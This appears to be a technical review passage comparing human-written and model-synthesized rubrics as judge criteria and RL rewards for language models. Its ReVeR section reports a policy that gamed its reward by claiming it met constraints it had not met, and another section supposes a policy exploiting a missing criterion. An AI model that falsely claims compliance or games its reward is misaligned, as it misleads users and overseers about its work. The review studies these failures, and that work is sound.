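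More human criteria did help. Gemini-3-Flash already reached 75.4 per cent with two randomly chosen criteria from the human rubric, and rose to 85.3 per cent with up to eight. GPT-4o-mini rose from 64.5 to 72.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the content of the generated rubrics rather than a lack of computation.

This conclusion is reasonable for the methods tested, but the two experiments aren't symmetrical. The human experiment removed criteria from finished rubrics and put them back, while the model experiment repeated a procedure that may have been flawed from the start. If a prompt is only about whether the response obeys the user, 32 drafts will probably all check obedience. The result doesn't rule out a better use of the same computation, such as a separate query about whether the request is feasible, complete and safe.

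A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that the problem is the content of the rubrics. Two people and Gemini judged 100 of the pairs, using both the human rubrics and rubrics written by Gemini. With the human rubrics, the people were right in 92 per cent of cases and Gemini in 83 per cent. With Gemini's rubrics, the people were right in 61 per cent and Gemini in 54 per cent. Replacing the rubric changed accuracy by about 30 points, while replacing the judge changed it by 7 to 9. A more capable judge can't do much better if it faithfully follows a rubric that rewards the wrong things. It would be useful to know how the two people would have done without any rubric, since they might have beaten 61 per cent by ignoring Gemini's criteria.

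### What the generated rubrics contain

Zhang and colleagues compared the content of rubrics generated by five methods with that of the human rubrics. A generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject the same responses as a human criterion. For example, "Is the explanation detailed?" doesn't match "Does it mention concept X?"

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Coverage of human criteria | Generated criteria without a match |
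|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

The best coverage is only 54 per cent, and CheckEval has the advantage of starting from general criteria that people have curated. These figures are far below the 90.9 per cent in *DOGBENCH*, but that study used a research agent and counted partial matches. A Qwen model judged the matches in RubricBench and agreed with human annotators on 79 per cent of 200 sampled criteria.

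Zhang and colleagues call the last column the hallucination rate, but like Dhole and Agichtein, they use "hallucination" for every criterion without a human counterpart. Under their strict rule, even a vaguer version of a human criterion counts as one.

A separate analysis in the same paper suggests that most unmatched criteria aren't inventions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was for the user's request, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 1 means irrelevant or invented. It rated 17.9 per cent of the model-written criteria and 10.1 per cent of the human ones as 1. Model-written criteria were also more often rigid without being necessary (13.7 per cent against 8.4), for example by demanding a particular software library that nobody requested. These are real weaknesses, but they affect far fewer criteria than the 54 to 76 per cent that went unmatched.

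Matching the human rubric more closely doesn't reliably make a judge more accurate either. DeepSeek-v3.2 was 53.8 per cent accurate as a judge with CheckEval's rubrics and 57.8 per cent with those from OpenRubrics, although CheckEval has the higher coverage. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) found a clearer example in *From Cases to Criteria*. They kept the judge fixed and replaced the rubric generator, Qwen3.7-flash, with the newer Qwen3.8-flash. Judge accuracy rose from 47.1 to 54.9 per cent and coverage from 40 to 53 per cent, even though the unmatched share also rose, from 59 to 71 per cent. The additional matches, or perhaps some of the unmatched criteria, apparently helped accuracy more than the clutter hurt it.

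### Two inverted verdicts

In one of Zhang and colleagues' case studies, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, another kind of database, and wants it "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric requires the response to admit this, state which queries it supports and excludes, and provide code for the supported ones. The generated rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement and asks for a specific parsing library and programming pattern.

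One response offers a partial converter and claims that it handles everything. The other explains why full conversion isn't feasible and proposes a limited version. The human rubric favors the honest response, while the generated rubric favors the one with the false claim.

The other user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. A single deposit of 120,000 would grow to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3 per cent a year, but to about 519,000 at 5 per cent. The human rubric requires a response to point out that information is missing, ask for it and avoid a specific calculation based on guesses. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards a response that assumes 3 per cent and calculates a result, and penalizes one that asks for the rate.

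Neither case requires much specialist knowledge. A capable model can probably explain that an interest calculation needs a rate if asked directly. The generator's mistake, here and in the bicarbonate rubric, was to accept the user's premise and write criteria for carrying out the request.

The savings case also shows that a human rubric can contain a debatable preference. Some users would prefer a calculation that clearly labels 3 per cent as an assumption and asks for the actual rate. Such a response would satisfy two of the three human criteria but fail the one against guessing. If the people who labelled the preferred responses shared the rubric writers' views on guessing, the human rubrics would predict the labels partly for that reason.

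Zhang and colleagues describe the SQL case in two ways that may conflict. In one place, they say the response that proposes a limited version has functional code. Elsewhere, they list the same request as an example of a judge's error, in which the judge wrongly chooses a response whose conversion logic consists only of comments. The two descriptions may refer to different pairs of responses to the same prompt. If they refer to the same pair, they contradict each other about which response is better.

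### Errors that remain with human rubrics

Even with human rubrics, the best judges get about 15 per cent of the pairs wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguity in human preferences and partly to judges not applying the rubric properly.

One rubric required a complete replacement for a function in a program that places planets. The judge noted that one response didn't provide this, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, a criterion required a real NFL quarterback. Neither response met it, so the judge chose the response that met more of the remaining criteria. In a third case, both responses met every criterion, and the judge added its own standard to break the tie.

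A reward that adds up the verdicts automatically would avoid the first error, because the judge couldn't overrule its own findings. It wouldn't fix the second, because the judge was already adding up unweighted criteria, and the human rubrics don't show which requirements are decisive.

In the 100-pair experiment, people made 8 errors with the human rubrics and Gemini made 17, so perhaps half of a judge's errors come from applying the rubric poorly. Some of the rest come from the rubrics themselves. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a user wants a polite email saying that he has no partners yet and will follow up later. The human rubric's criteria on completeness led the judge to choose a longer email with topics the user hadn't mentioned, although people preferred the short one.

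Wrong preference labels probably explain only a small part of the judge's errors with human rubrics. Sun and colleagues found 194 pairs that their judge got wrong with those rubrics. With criteria from their own method, the same judge got 152 of these right and 42 wrong. If wrong labels were the main problem, the judge should have got most of the 194 pairs wrong with both sets of criteria.

### How far the result extends

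A gap of 27 points can't hold for preference judgments in general. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 per cent on three easier benchmarks without any rubric, so even a perfect rubric could add only 13 points. When the model used rubrics it had written itself, its average fell to 78.5 per cent. So bad criteria can do harm on easy pairs too, but a good rubric has far more room to help on the difficult pairs selected for RubricBench.

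The gap was also smaller on medical questions. Deng and colleagues used 255 HealthBench questions, each with a good answer and a deliberately bad one. The physicians' rubrics scored the good answer higher in 56.1 per cent of cases, and rubrics written from the question alone did so in 40.0 per cent. Both figures are low, perhaps because the human-written answers in HealthBench don't score well on the physicians' criteria. The result still shows that the advantage of human rubrics varies considerably with the test.

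The generators in RubricBench also had less information than many developers would give them, with neither a reference answer nor sample responses. Sample responses alone may not help much, since Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which uses them, reached only 57.6 per cent in Sun and colleagues' test. A reference answer might help more. If the reference answer to the savings question had included a request for the interest rate, the generator could have based a criterion on it.

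Finally, picking the better of two responses differs from training a policy. The RubricBench judge compares two responses and must choose one, while GRPO requires a separate score for each response. Most response pairs in training are also likely to be easier than those in RubricBench, so a rubric that often fails on the benchmark may still give a useful reward on average. That would be consistent with the near tie between the two kinds of rubric in some training experiments.

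However, the difficult pairs may matter more as training continues. If a rubric rewards long, confident answers that ignore the real problem, the policy will learn to produce more of them, and its responses will start to resemble the misleading ones in RubricBench. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which tests reward models both on preference pairs and in training, reports that a rubric's similarity to a reference rubric, its preference accuracy and its usefulness in training are distinct properties.

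### Later generators on the same pairs

Later papers measure accuracy on RubricBench in different ways, so the table should not be read as a single ranking.

| Criteria | What the test counts | Accuracy | Human rubrics in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's own rubrics, from Sun and colleagues | All 1,147 pairs | 60.3% | – |
| Rubricon, from Tkachenko and colleagues | Only pairs with scores more than 0.10 apart | 59.8% | – |
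| RubricDuo, from Deng and colleagues | 230 pairs kept for testing | 53.3% | 75.1% |
| Support Vector Rubrics, from Sun and colleagues | All 1,147 pairs | 82.8% | 83.1% |

RubricDuo gives the generator access to 917 of RubricBench's human rubrics. It sorts their criteria by the requirement they express, such as staying within a budget, and retrieves relevant ones even from unrelated tasks. For example, a criterion about service charges in a restaurant rubric can help with a hotel question about hidden fees. With Qwen3.7-flash, the method raised accuracy from 47.1 to 53.3 per cent, or about 14 more correct pairs out of 230. With Qwen3.8-flash, it gained only one point over rubrics written from the question alone, so much of the benefit may disappear as generators improve.

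Support Vector Rubrics is the only method in the table that comes close to human rubrics, and it works quite differently. Sun and colleagues used about 36,600 examples from HelpSteer3, in which people had chosen between two responses. A language model proposed criteria that distinguish the preferred response from the other, and these went into a shared bank of about 1,000. For each new prompt, a small neural network selects six criteria from the bank. The judge compares the two responses on each, and the verdicts are combined as

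margin = sum of (relevance to the prompt × importance × verdict)

A verdict is positive if it favors the first response and negative if it favors the second. Training sets the relevance and importance values so that the margin favors the responses people preferred. The method then looks for pairs that it still gets wrong, or gets right by only a small margin, and adds criteria for them.

When Sun and colleagues kept the same six criteria but replaced the learned weights with equal ones, accuracy fell from 82.8 to 64.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis of missing content is therefore incomplete, at least for general criteria like these, because the criteria can be good enough while their weights are badly wrong.

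The method needs no human rubrics, but it depends on tens of thousands of human preferences. HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the test sets, which guards against memorized pairs, but the bank may still reflect the habits of the people who labelled both sets. One of its criteria also penalizes unrequested additions, which should help on a test with many long, inferior responses. The score of a judge that always picked the shorter response would help show how much this matters.

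On safety, Support Vector Rubrics reached 83.8 per cent, against 92.5 with human rubrics. They also have no criterion for whether a response did what the user asked. When a user asked for a self-introduction to be polished, the method ranked a neat list of suggestions above the revised text. A policy trained with these rubrics could exploit this by giving advice instead of doing the task, but Sun and colleagues tested them only on response pairs and didn't train a policy.

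## Experiments that train models on each kind of rubric

In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model on both kinds of rubric, and it scored 1.1 percentage points higher with model-written rubrics than with physician-written ones. This looks very different from the result in RubricBench, where human rubrics made judges 22 to 28 points more accurate. But Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric generator reference answers, and the 1.1-point lead may well be due to chance.

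### Six ways to train one model

Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench because its conversations already have physician-written rubrics. They set aside 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations for testing and trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, on about 3,500 of the others. Five of the six runs used GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini rating each response from 1 to 10. These runs differed mainly in what GPT-4o-mini received besides the prompt and the response. The sixth run trained the model to imitate expert answers, without a judge. Each trained model's final score is the share of points it earned on the physicians' criteria for the test conversations.

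| What the judge saw during training | Score, % |
|---|---|
| Synthesized rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Synthesized rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7 |
| Neither | 23.9 |
| No judge (imitation of expert answers) | 20.4 |

Imitation gave the lowest score, perhaps because physicians' own answers don't score highly on HealthBench's criteria, as Tkachenko and colleagues noticed.

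Compared with a plain rating, a reference-free rubric added 8.1 points and a reference answer without a rubric added 7.8. A rubric written from a reference answer added 12.0 points. That is well below 15.9, the sum of the other two gains, so rubrics and reference answers apparently give the judge some of the same information.

### Clinicians contributed to both kinds of rubric

Gunjal and colleagues report that 4,203 of the HealthBench conversations have an ideal answer vetted by licensed clinicians. These are presumably the reference answers given to the generator. If they are spread evenly, about 3,360 belong to conversations outside the test set, which is close to the 3,500 used for training. The near tie is therefore between criteria that clinicians wrote and criteria that a language model wrote from answers clinicians had approved.

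The two cents per rubric in Shah and colleagues' study didn't include the cost of reference answers. A developer who already has vetted answers can convert them into rubrics for a similar amount, but a developer without them must pay experts to write or check an answer to every question, which could cost nearly as much as having them write the rubrics.

The test probably favored the physicians' rubrics because its criteria were of the same kind. Models trained on the synthesized rubrics still did about as well, which is the strongest evidence for those rubrics in this experiment.

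The training procedure may have put the physicians' rubrics at a disadvantage, though. The judge is instructed to give a higher score to a response that "satisfies all rubrics", but HealthBench's negative criteria describe errors. A judge that followed the instruction literally would reward those errors, unless Gunjal and colleagues reworded the criteria or the judge took account of their negative points. The pitfall criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' own rubrics are worded positively, so they avoid this problem.

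The single rating from 1 to 10 also hides differences between rubrics. If a response deserves 62 per cent on one rubric and 68 on the other, GPT-4o-mini might give it a 7 both times. A weighted sum would preserve the difference, so the near tie might not hold with that scoring. It isn't clear which rubrics would gain, since in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* a weighted sum of physicians' criteria did more damage than an overall rating.

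### How much of the difference could be chance

Gunjal and colleagues give no intervals for these scores, but the *Rubricon* training experiment offers a rough guide to the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Its interval extended about 1.1 points either way on 500 prompts. With 1,000 prompts and similar variability, that margin would be about 0.8 points, so a lead of 1.1 points would just exceed it. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs, which can end with different scores even with the same rubrics because the policy samples different responses during training.

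A second set of runs suggests how large that variation could be. In these runs, Gunjal and colleagues removed parts of the synthesized rubrics to see which parts mattered.

| Synthesized rubrics, written with a reference answer | Score, % |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 37.2 |
| All criteria, without the importance labels | 38.8 |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2 |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9 |

The first row appears to describe the same condition that scored 35.9 in the main comparison, since the policy, number of training prompts, test set and generator (o3-mini with reference answers) all match. The paper doesn't state whether the judge in this second set of experiments gave one overall rating or a verdict on each criterion. If it gave an overall rating both times, two runs of the same experiment differed by 1.3 points, more than the 1.1-point gap between rubric authors. If it gave separate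 verdicts in the second set, changing how points were added up affected the score more than changing the rubrics' author did. Gunjal and colleagues' other experiments favored the overall rating, so a switch to separate verdicts wouldn't obviously explain a higher score.

If the two runs were true repeats, and 1.3 points is a typical gap between repeats, the main comparison would be compatible with physicians' rubrics being anywhere from about 1.5 points better to 3.5 points worse. One pair of runs is a poor basis for this estimate. Gunjal and colleagues call the two kinds of rubric comparable, which is fair. They also describe the 1.6-point effect of the importance labels as minimal.

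Removing the pitfalls didn't change the score. This may be because the generator wrote poor pitfalls or because there were few to remove. None of these runs tested removing the physicians' negative criteria, so the result doesn't show that penalties are useless in general.

The near tie from 2025 may also depend on how much room the policy had to improve. Every run in which the judge or the generator had access to clinicians' work, apart from imitation, ended between 31.7 and 38.8 per cent. In the 2026 *Rubricon* experiment, the newer Qwen3.5-9B reached 73.9 per cent on HealthBench prompts with synthesized rubrics. The judges and test prompts differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Any sensible rubric will penalize a weak policy's basic faults, but a stronger policy's remaining faults may be ones that only a doctor would think of. The 2025 result therefore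 doesn't show what would happen with a policy from 2026.

### Rubrics without a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" a judge that compares responses with a reference answer. The scores are 32.0 and 31.7 per cent, and this 0.3-point difference is smaller than any plausible estimate of the error. The experiment therefore shows no measurable benefit for a developer who replaces reference answers with reference-free rubrics.

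Reference-free rubrics do about eight points better than the plain rating. This comparison is more useful because neither the judge nor the generator has expert help with the question. To test how much the generator matters, Gunjal and colleagues had six models write reference-free rubrics and trained a policy on each set. They report about 4,000 training prompts instead of 3,500.

| Generator, without reference answers | Score, % |
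|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7 |
| o3-mini | 32.4 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1 |

Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without a reference answer came within 0.6 points of the physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that purely synthesized rubrics fall short. The evidence supports this for o3-mini, because reference answers raised its result by 3.5 points, but it is much weaker for GPT-4o. They didn't report a matching run in which GPT-4o had reference answers, so we can't tell whether these would have helped it as much.

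They also conclude that larger or more capable models generally write more effective rubrics, but apart from GPT-4o's lead, the table hardly shows this. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than the 32-billion one, and the 72-billion model was only 0.8 points ahead of the smallest.

The policy trained with Qwen-7B-Instruct's rubrics scored eight points higher than the one trained on GPT-4o-mini's plain ratings. This is surprising because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both cases and is probably the more knowledgeable model. Any list of criteria may lead the judge to reward more complete responses, and HealthBench also awards points for completeness. If so, part of the eight-point difference comes from favouring completeness in general and depends little on the content of the criteria. Training a policy with a judge told only to prefer more complete answers would test this.

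The format of the test can't account for all of the benefit, because training on rubrics also helped on a multiple-choice test, which gives no credit for covering extra points. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on their synthesized science rubrics and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It scored up to 7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain ratings. That experiment had no expert-written rubrics, however, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

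### Physicians' criteria and a short general list

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) also compared rubrics on HealthBench, using Qwen3-4B. They wrote 13 general criteria based on HealthBench's rubrics and used the same 13 for every conversation. They compared these with rubrics specific to each conversation, apparently the ones physicians wrote.

Their method introduces the general criteria one at a time, every 50 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. This is meant to stop the policy from finding a shortcut that satisfies a fixed list. In the full version, a frozen copy of the untrained policy compares responses in pairs on each criterion, and a response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The table gives the improvement over the untrained model, in per cent.

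| Reward | Full HealthBench | Consensus subset |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric reward, without the gradual introduction | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Instance-specific rubrics | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| General criteria, one at a time | 13.4 | 23.9 |
| General criteria, one at a time, with paired comparisons | 14.6 | 25.4 |

On the full benchmark, the instance-specific rubrics did clearly better than the standard reward, which seems to have used all the general criteria at once. This supports writing criteria for each question, but the general criteria did just as well when they were introduced gradually. The order and weighting of the criteria thus mattered as much as whether they were written for the particular patient. Gunjal and colleagues had found in 2025 that a fixed list of four generic criteria did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. This may be partly because the policy was rewarded for all four from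 the start.

The large gains on the consensus subset call for some caution because HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria are themselves general, so the list of 13 may overlap heavily with what that subset measures. Motwani and colleagues give no intervals for either column. The general criteria also draw indirectly on physicians' expertise, so the experiment doesn't compare doctors with a language model working on its own.

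### Training on expert criteria alone

In 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on expert criteria to demonstrate their grading software, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. They used 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complicated instructions, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria per prompt. They trained for 50 steps using LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights.

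Every five steps, they tested the policy on 81 prompts not used for training. The average score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at step 25, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The responses also became a third shorter, so added length doesn't explain the higher scores. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

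Rao and Callison-Burch chose step 25 as the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts on which they measured the gain, which makes the gain look larger than it is. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.017. If all ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best one would appear about 0.026 better than it was, which is two thirds of the reported gain of 0.039. The inflation is probably smaller, because the checkpoints answered the same prompts, so their errors should be similar.

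They also had the policies from before training and from step 25 write new responses, which GPT-5.4-mini graded. The step-25 policy scored 0.023 higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The score on the reward itself also peaked in the third pass through the data and then fell. So the run offers modest evidence that expert criteria work as a reward. It included no policy trained on synthesized criteria, so it can't show that expert criteria work better.

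Judging roughly 12,800 responses over all 50 steps of this experiment cost about $12, or a tenth of a cent per response. At that price, judging one pass through 20,000 prompts would cost about $300 instead of the $15,000 implied by Shah and colleagues' costs, and expert-written rubrics would make up almost the entire budget.

### Checklists for following instructions

RLCF, the early checklist method, uses direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO trains the model on pairs of responses collected beforehand, making the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

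In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rated both from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. The judge's score for each item was the average of 25 ratings. The researchers then combined the item scores into a weighted average and kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on at least one item. Training took about three hours on eight H100 processors, but the judging took almost four days on the same hardware.

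They tested the result on five benchmarks. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether a response meets stated constraints. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge model rates the response above one from GPT-4. In the table, the IFEval figures are averages of the benchmark's four scores, and the FollowBench figures are the share of responses that meet every constraint.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
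|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists from the instruction alone | 75.8 | 84.3 | 72.8 | – | – |
| Checklists from sample responses | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The second row is the best control because it uses the same judge and the same number of ratings, and lacks only the checklist. The checklist version did better on all five benchmarks, by 3 to 8 points. Gunjal and colleagues also found that synthesized rubrics give a more useful reward than the same judge's plain ratings.

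The method of writing the checklists had a less consistent effect. Models trained with checklists based on sample responses scored 2.5 points higher on FollowBench and 2.8 points higher on IFEval than models trained with checklists written without them, but no higher on InFoBench. Training with checklists written without sample responses lowered the IFEval score. The developers warn that their trained models' scores varied moderately on IFEval, so the smaller differences there may be noise.

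Skywork is a reward model that gives each response a single number. On the difficult chat pairs in RewardBench, a test of preference accuracy, it was right 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for the checklists. The policy trained on Skywork's scores also did slightly better than the checklist policy on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. But it got worse on IFEval and FollowBench, where the checklist policy improved. A reward that predicts people's choices more accurately can therefore be worse for teaching a model to follow instructions.

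The main experiments don't include a policy trained on human-written checklists. DPO also gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward than GRPO does. The judge scores only responses that the policy wrote before training, so the policy can't learn new exploits from the judge's scores as it trains. RLCF's gains therefore don't show how well its checklists would work in a long GRPO run.

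### Whether better rubrics make better policies

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of synthesizing rubrics for writing tasks, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. In the first, Qwen3-32B wrote the whole rubric in response to one query. In the second, it proposed 15 to 20 dimensions of quality, merged them into five to eight, and then described in detail what would earn each score. The policy first learned to imitate whichever of five responses scored highest on the rubric, then trained with reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table shows the policy's scores on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests.

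| Rubrics | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.047 |
| Three steps | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.047 |

The untrained model scored 0.681. The three-step rubrics were much better overall, but reinforcement learning added the same amount with either kind, so their whole advantage of 0.097 was there before the rubrics served as a reward. It could have come from better examples for imitation. It could also have come from the policy reading a rubric with every request, even during the test, since a detailed rubric helps a writer as detailed instructions do. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the policy never saw the rubric, so its gains must have come from the reward.

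Zhao and colleagues used human-curated rubrics only in a separate test without training, in which six existing models revised their texts after rubric-based feedback. Human rubrics led to the best revisions for one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.838 with human rubrics and 0.864 with rubrics from a small generator trained on the three-step examples. The scores show that synthesized rubrics can be as useful as human ones for guiding revisions, as measured by WritingBench's own automatic judge.

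*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tests more cleanly whether rubrics closer to the experts' produce better policies. Its reward model, ReVeR, has two versions that use the same judge but different rubric generators. The first generator learned to imitate a stronger model's rubrics. The second was then trained further, with a reward whenever its rubrics led the judge to choose the response people preferred. This extra training made its rubrics less like the experts', because the generator replaced some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy.

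The table compares the two versions with two earlier reward models. Similarity to the experts' rubrics is the F1 score on RubricBench's chat prompts. The last two columns give the average score over four benchmarks after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with each reward. Before training, its average was 53.9.

| Reward model | Similarity to experts' rubrics | Preference accuracy | Policy after DPO | Policy after GRPO |
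|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 22.8 | 63.9 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 23.6 | 66.3 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, first generator | 32.1 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, second generator | 27.0 | 69.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

The second ReVeR version's rubrics were five points less similar to the experts' rubrics than the first version's, and eight points less similar on instruction-following prompts. The policies trained with the two versions performed about equally well, with the first slightly ahead under DPO and the second under GRPO. Losing some of the experts' criteria apparently did no measurable harm on these benchmarks. This helps explain why synthesized rubrics that cover only some of the experts' criteria can train policies nearly as well as the experts' rubrics do.

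Preference accuracy isn't a safe guide to how well a reward model will train a policy either. Of the two earlier reward models, Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM, but its GRPO policy ended up worse than the untrained model. That policy's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 52.9 to 62.0 per cent, while its score on MulDimIF, a test of obeying constraints, fell from 51.7 to 39.3. The policy had learned to claim explicitly that it had met the requirements, which it did in 56 of its 541 answers to IFEval prompts, compared with one for the untrained model. Rubric-ARM's judge only reads the responses, so it can mistake such a claim for compliance, whereas ReVeR's judge can run a program to count the words. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM under DPO, which used a fixed set of responses, still improved slightly on average. The reward model became harmful only when the policy could write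 new responses for it to judge.

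## How much expert input a generator needs

Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 3.9 points higher when the rubric generator had a reference answer than when it had only the question. Experts can also help a generator in other ways, some of which take less work than providing a reference answer and some of which take more.

| What experts supply | What it passes on | Expert labour |
|---|---|---|
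| Nothing | Nothing beyond what the generator learned in its own training | None |
| General principles | How to word criteria, or which standards a profession applies | One document |
| Seed criteria | What matters across a field or type of task | Dozens or hundreds of criteria, with occasional revisions |
| Example rubrics | How experts break a question down into criteria | Hundreds or thousands of rubrics |
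| Reference answers | Facts about each question | An answer to write or check for every question |
| Review of drafts | Corrections of errors the reviewer notices | Minutes or more for every question |
| Full rubrics | Whatever the expert thinks to include | 18 to 34 minutes per rubric in Shah and colleagues' study |

Experts write principles, seed criteria and example rubrics only once, so with a large training set these take very little expert time per question. The other three kinds of input take an expert's time for every question, but only they can supply a fact about a particular case. A seed criterion such as "checks for drug interactions" would direct the generator to the warfarin patient's medicines, but the generator would still need to have learned, or look up, that ibuprofen is the dangerous one.

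Some principles contain no professional knowledge. For example, Tkachenko and colleagues include the same guide to wording criteria in their generation prompts for every subject.

### Seed criteria for a whole field

Zhang and colleagues at Google Research have a model select criteria from a shared collection, which they built for a health assistant that also reads data from wearable sensors. A panel led by a physician went through 4,000 user queries to choose the yes-or-no criteria and arranged them as a tree. The shape of the tree sets the weights, because each branch divides its weight equally among the branches or criteria below it. A criterion on urgent referral would get half of its branch's weight if it had one neighbour, but a tenth if it had nine.

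Six other experts, only one of them a physician, then rated the assistant's responses. The intraclass correlation with their scores (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.876 for the tree and 0.291 for an existing judge that applies broad principles. That judge gave overall ratings, so part of the improvement may come from asking yes-or-no questions rather than from the experts' knowledge.

The collection also works as a GRPO reward, with three small Qwen models trained on it improving by 40 to 67 per cent, relative to their starting scores, on HealthBench's consensus subset. These gains don't show whether synthesized rubrics would have done as well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the selecting model may occasionally leave out a criterion that is rare but critical for safety, in which case the experts' work on it has no effect.

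*APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes criteria selected from an expert list and has a model rewrite them for each question. Physicians wrote the medical list, and a similar list for mathematics has 103 criteria. Models in different roles propose, merge and check the rewritten criteria without a reference answer. Each rewritten criterion keeps the identifier of the expert criterion it came from. If a policy keeps failing the same expert criterion across many questions, the system pauses reinforcement learning and trains the policy on good answers that address that weakness.

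The identifiers also make expert review more efficient. Experts look at samples where they disagree with the judge and decide whether the fault lies with the policy's response, the judge, the question's rubric or the original criterion. A correction to the original criterion carries over to all later rubrics based on it.

With APTER, Qwen3.5-9B's HealthBench score rose from 54.3 to 70.7. But the training included answers from a stronger model, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the expert criteria. The developers also used 500 of the 5,000 test conversations to choose which checkpoint to keep. In the *Rubricon* experiment, the same model rose from about 61 to 73.9 without seed criteria, although the judge and HealthBench prompts were different.

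Seed criteria can also improve coverage without making judges more accurate, as CheckEval's results in RubricBench suggest.

### Four criteria from a hundred graded examples

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used much less expert labour in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite users' questions as better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. At five minutes per rewrite, the grading would take about eight hours.

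From the explanations, Bansal and colleagues derived four criteria with fixed weights: keeping the user's intent (0.35), naming the key people, places or terms (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being a clean, single-line query (0.15). A judge model scores each from 0 to 2. Because the same four apply to every question, this is not a prompt-specific rubric. The reward combines the rubric score with a measure of how well the search worked:

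reward = a × search score + (1 − a) × rubric score

They trained with GRPO on 79,000 general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions, a public collection, and tested on another 9,000. The table shows how often one of the top three passages contained the answer and how many GRPO groups had rewards that differed enough to train on.

| Reward | Answer in top three, % | Usable groups, % |
|---|---|---|
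| No rewriting | 71.9 | – |
| Success or failure of the search | 68.0 | 6.5 |
| Graded search score | 71.9 | 41.4 |
| With rubric, a = 0.85 | 74.0 | 44.6 |
| With rubric, a = 0.70 | 73.6 | 43.9 |
| With rubric, a = 0.55 | 73.9 | 44.1 |

Bansal and colleagues emphasize the six-point gain over the success-or-failure reward. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the runs with graded rewards resampled groups whose rewards were all equal and the success-or-failure run didn't. The gain of about two points over the graded search score is better evidence that the rubric helps. It is larger than the likely sampling error on 9,000 test questions and hardly changes with the rubric's weight, but each setting had only one training run.

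The experiment shows that the four criteria help, but not that experts were needed to find them. A language model might well have suggested intent, key terms, specificity and clean formatting if asked what makes a good search query. Training a policy with four model-written criteria would have tested this. The 100 graded rewrites supplied both examples for the judge's prompt and the data for checking the judge, so the check may not have been independent.

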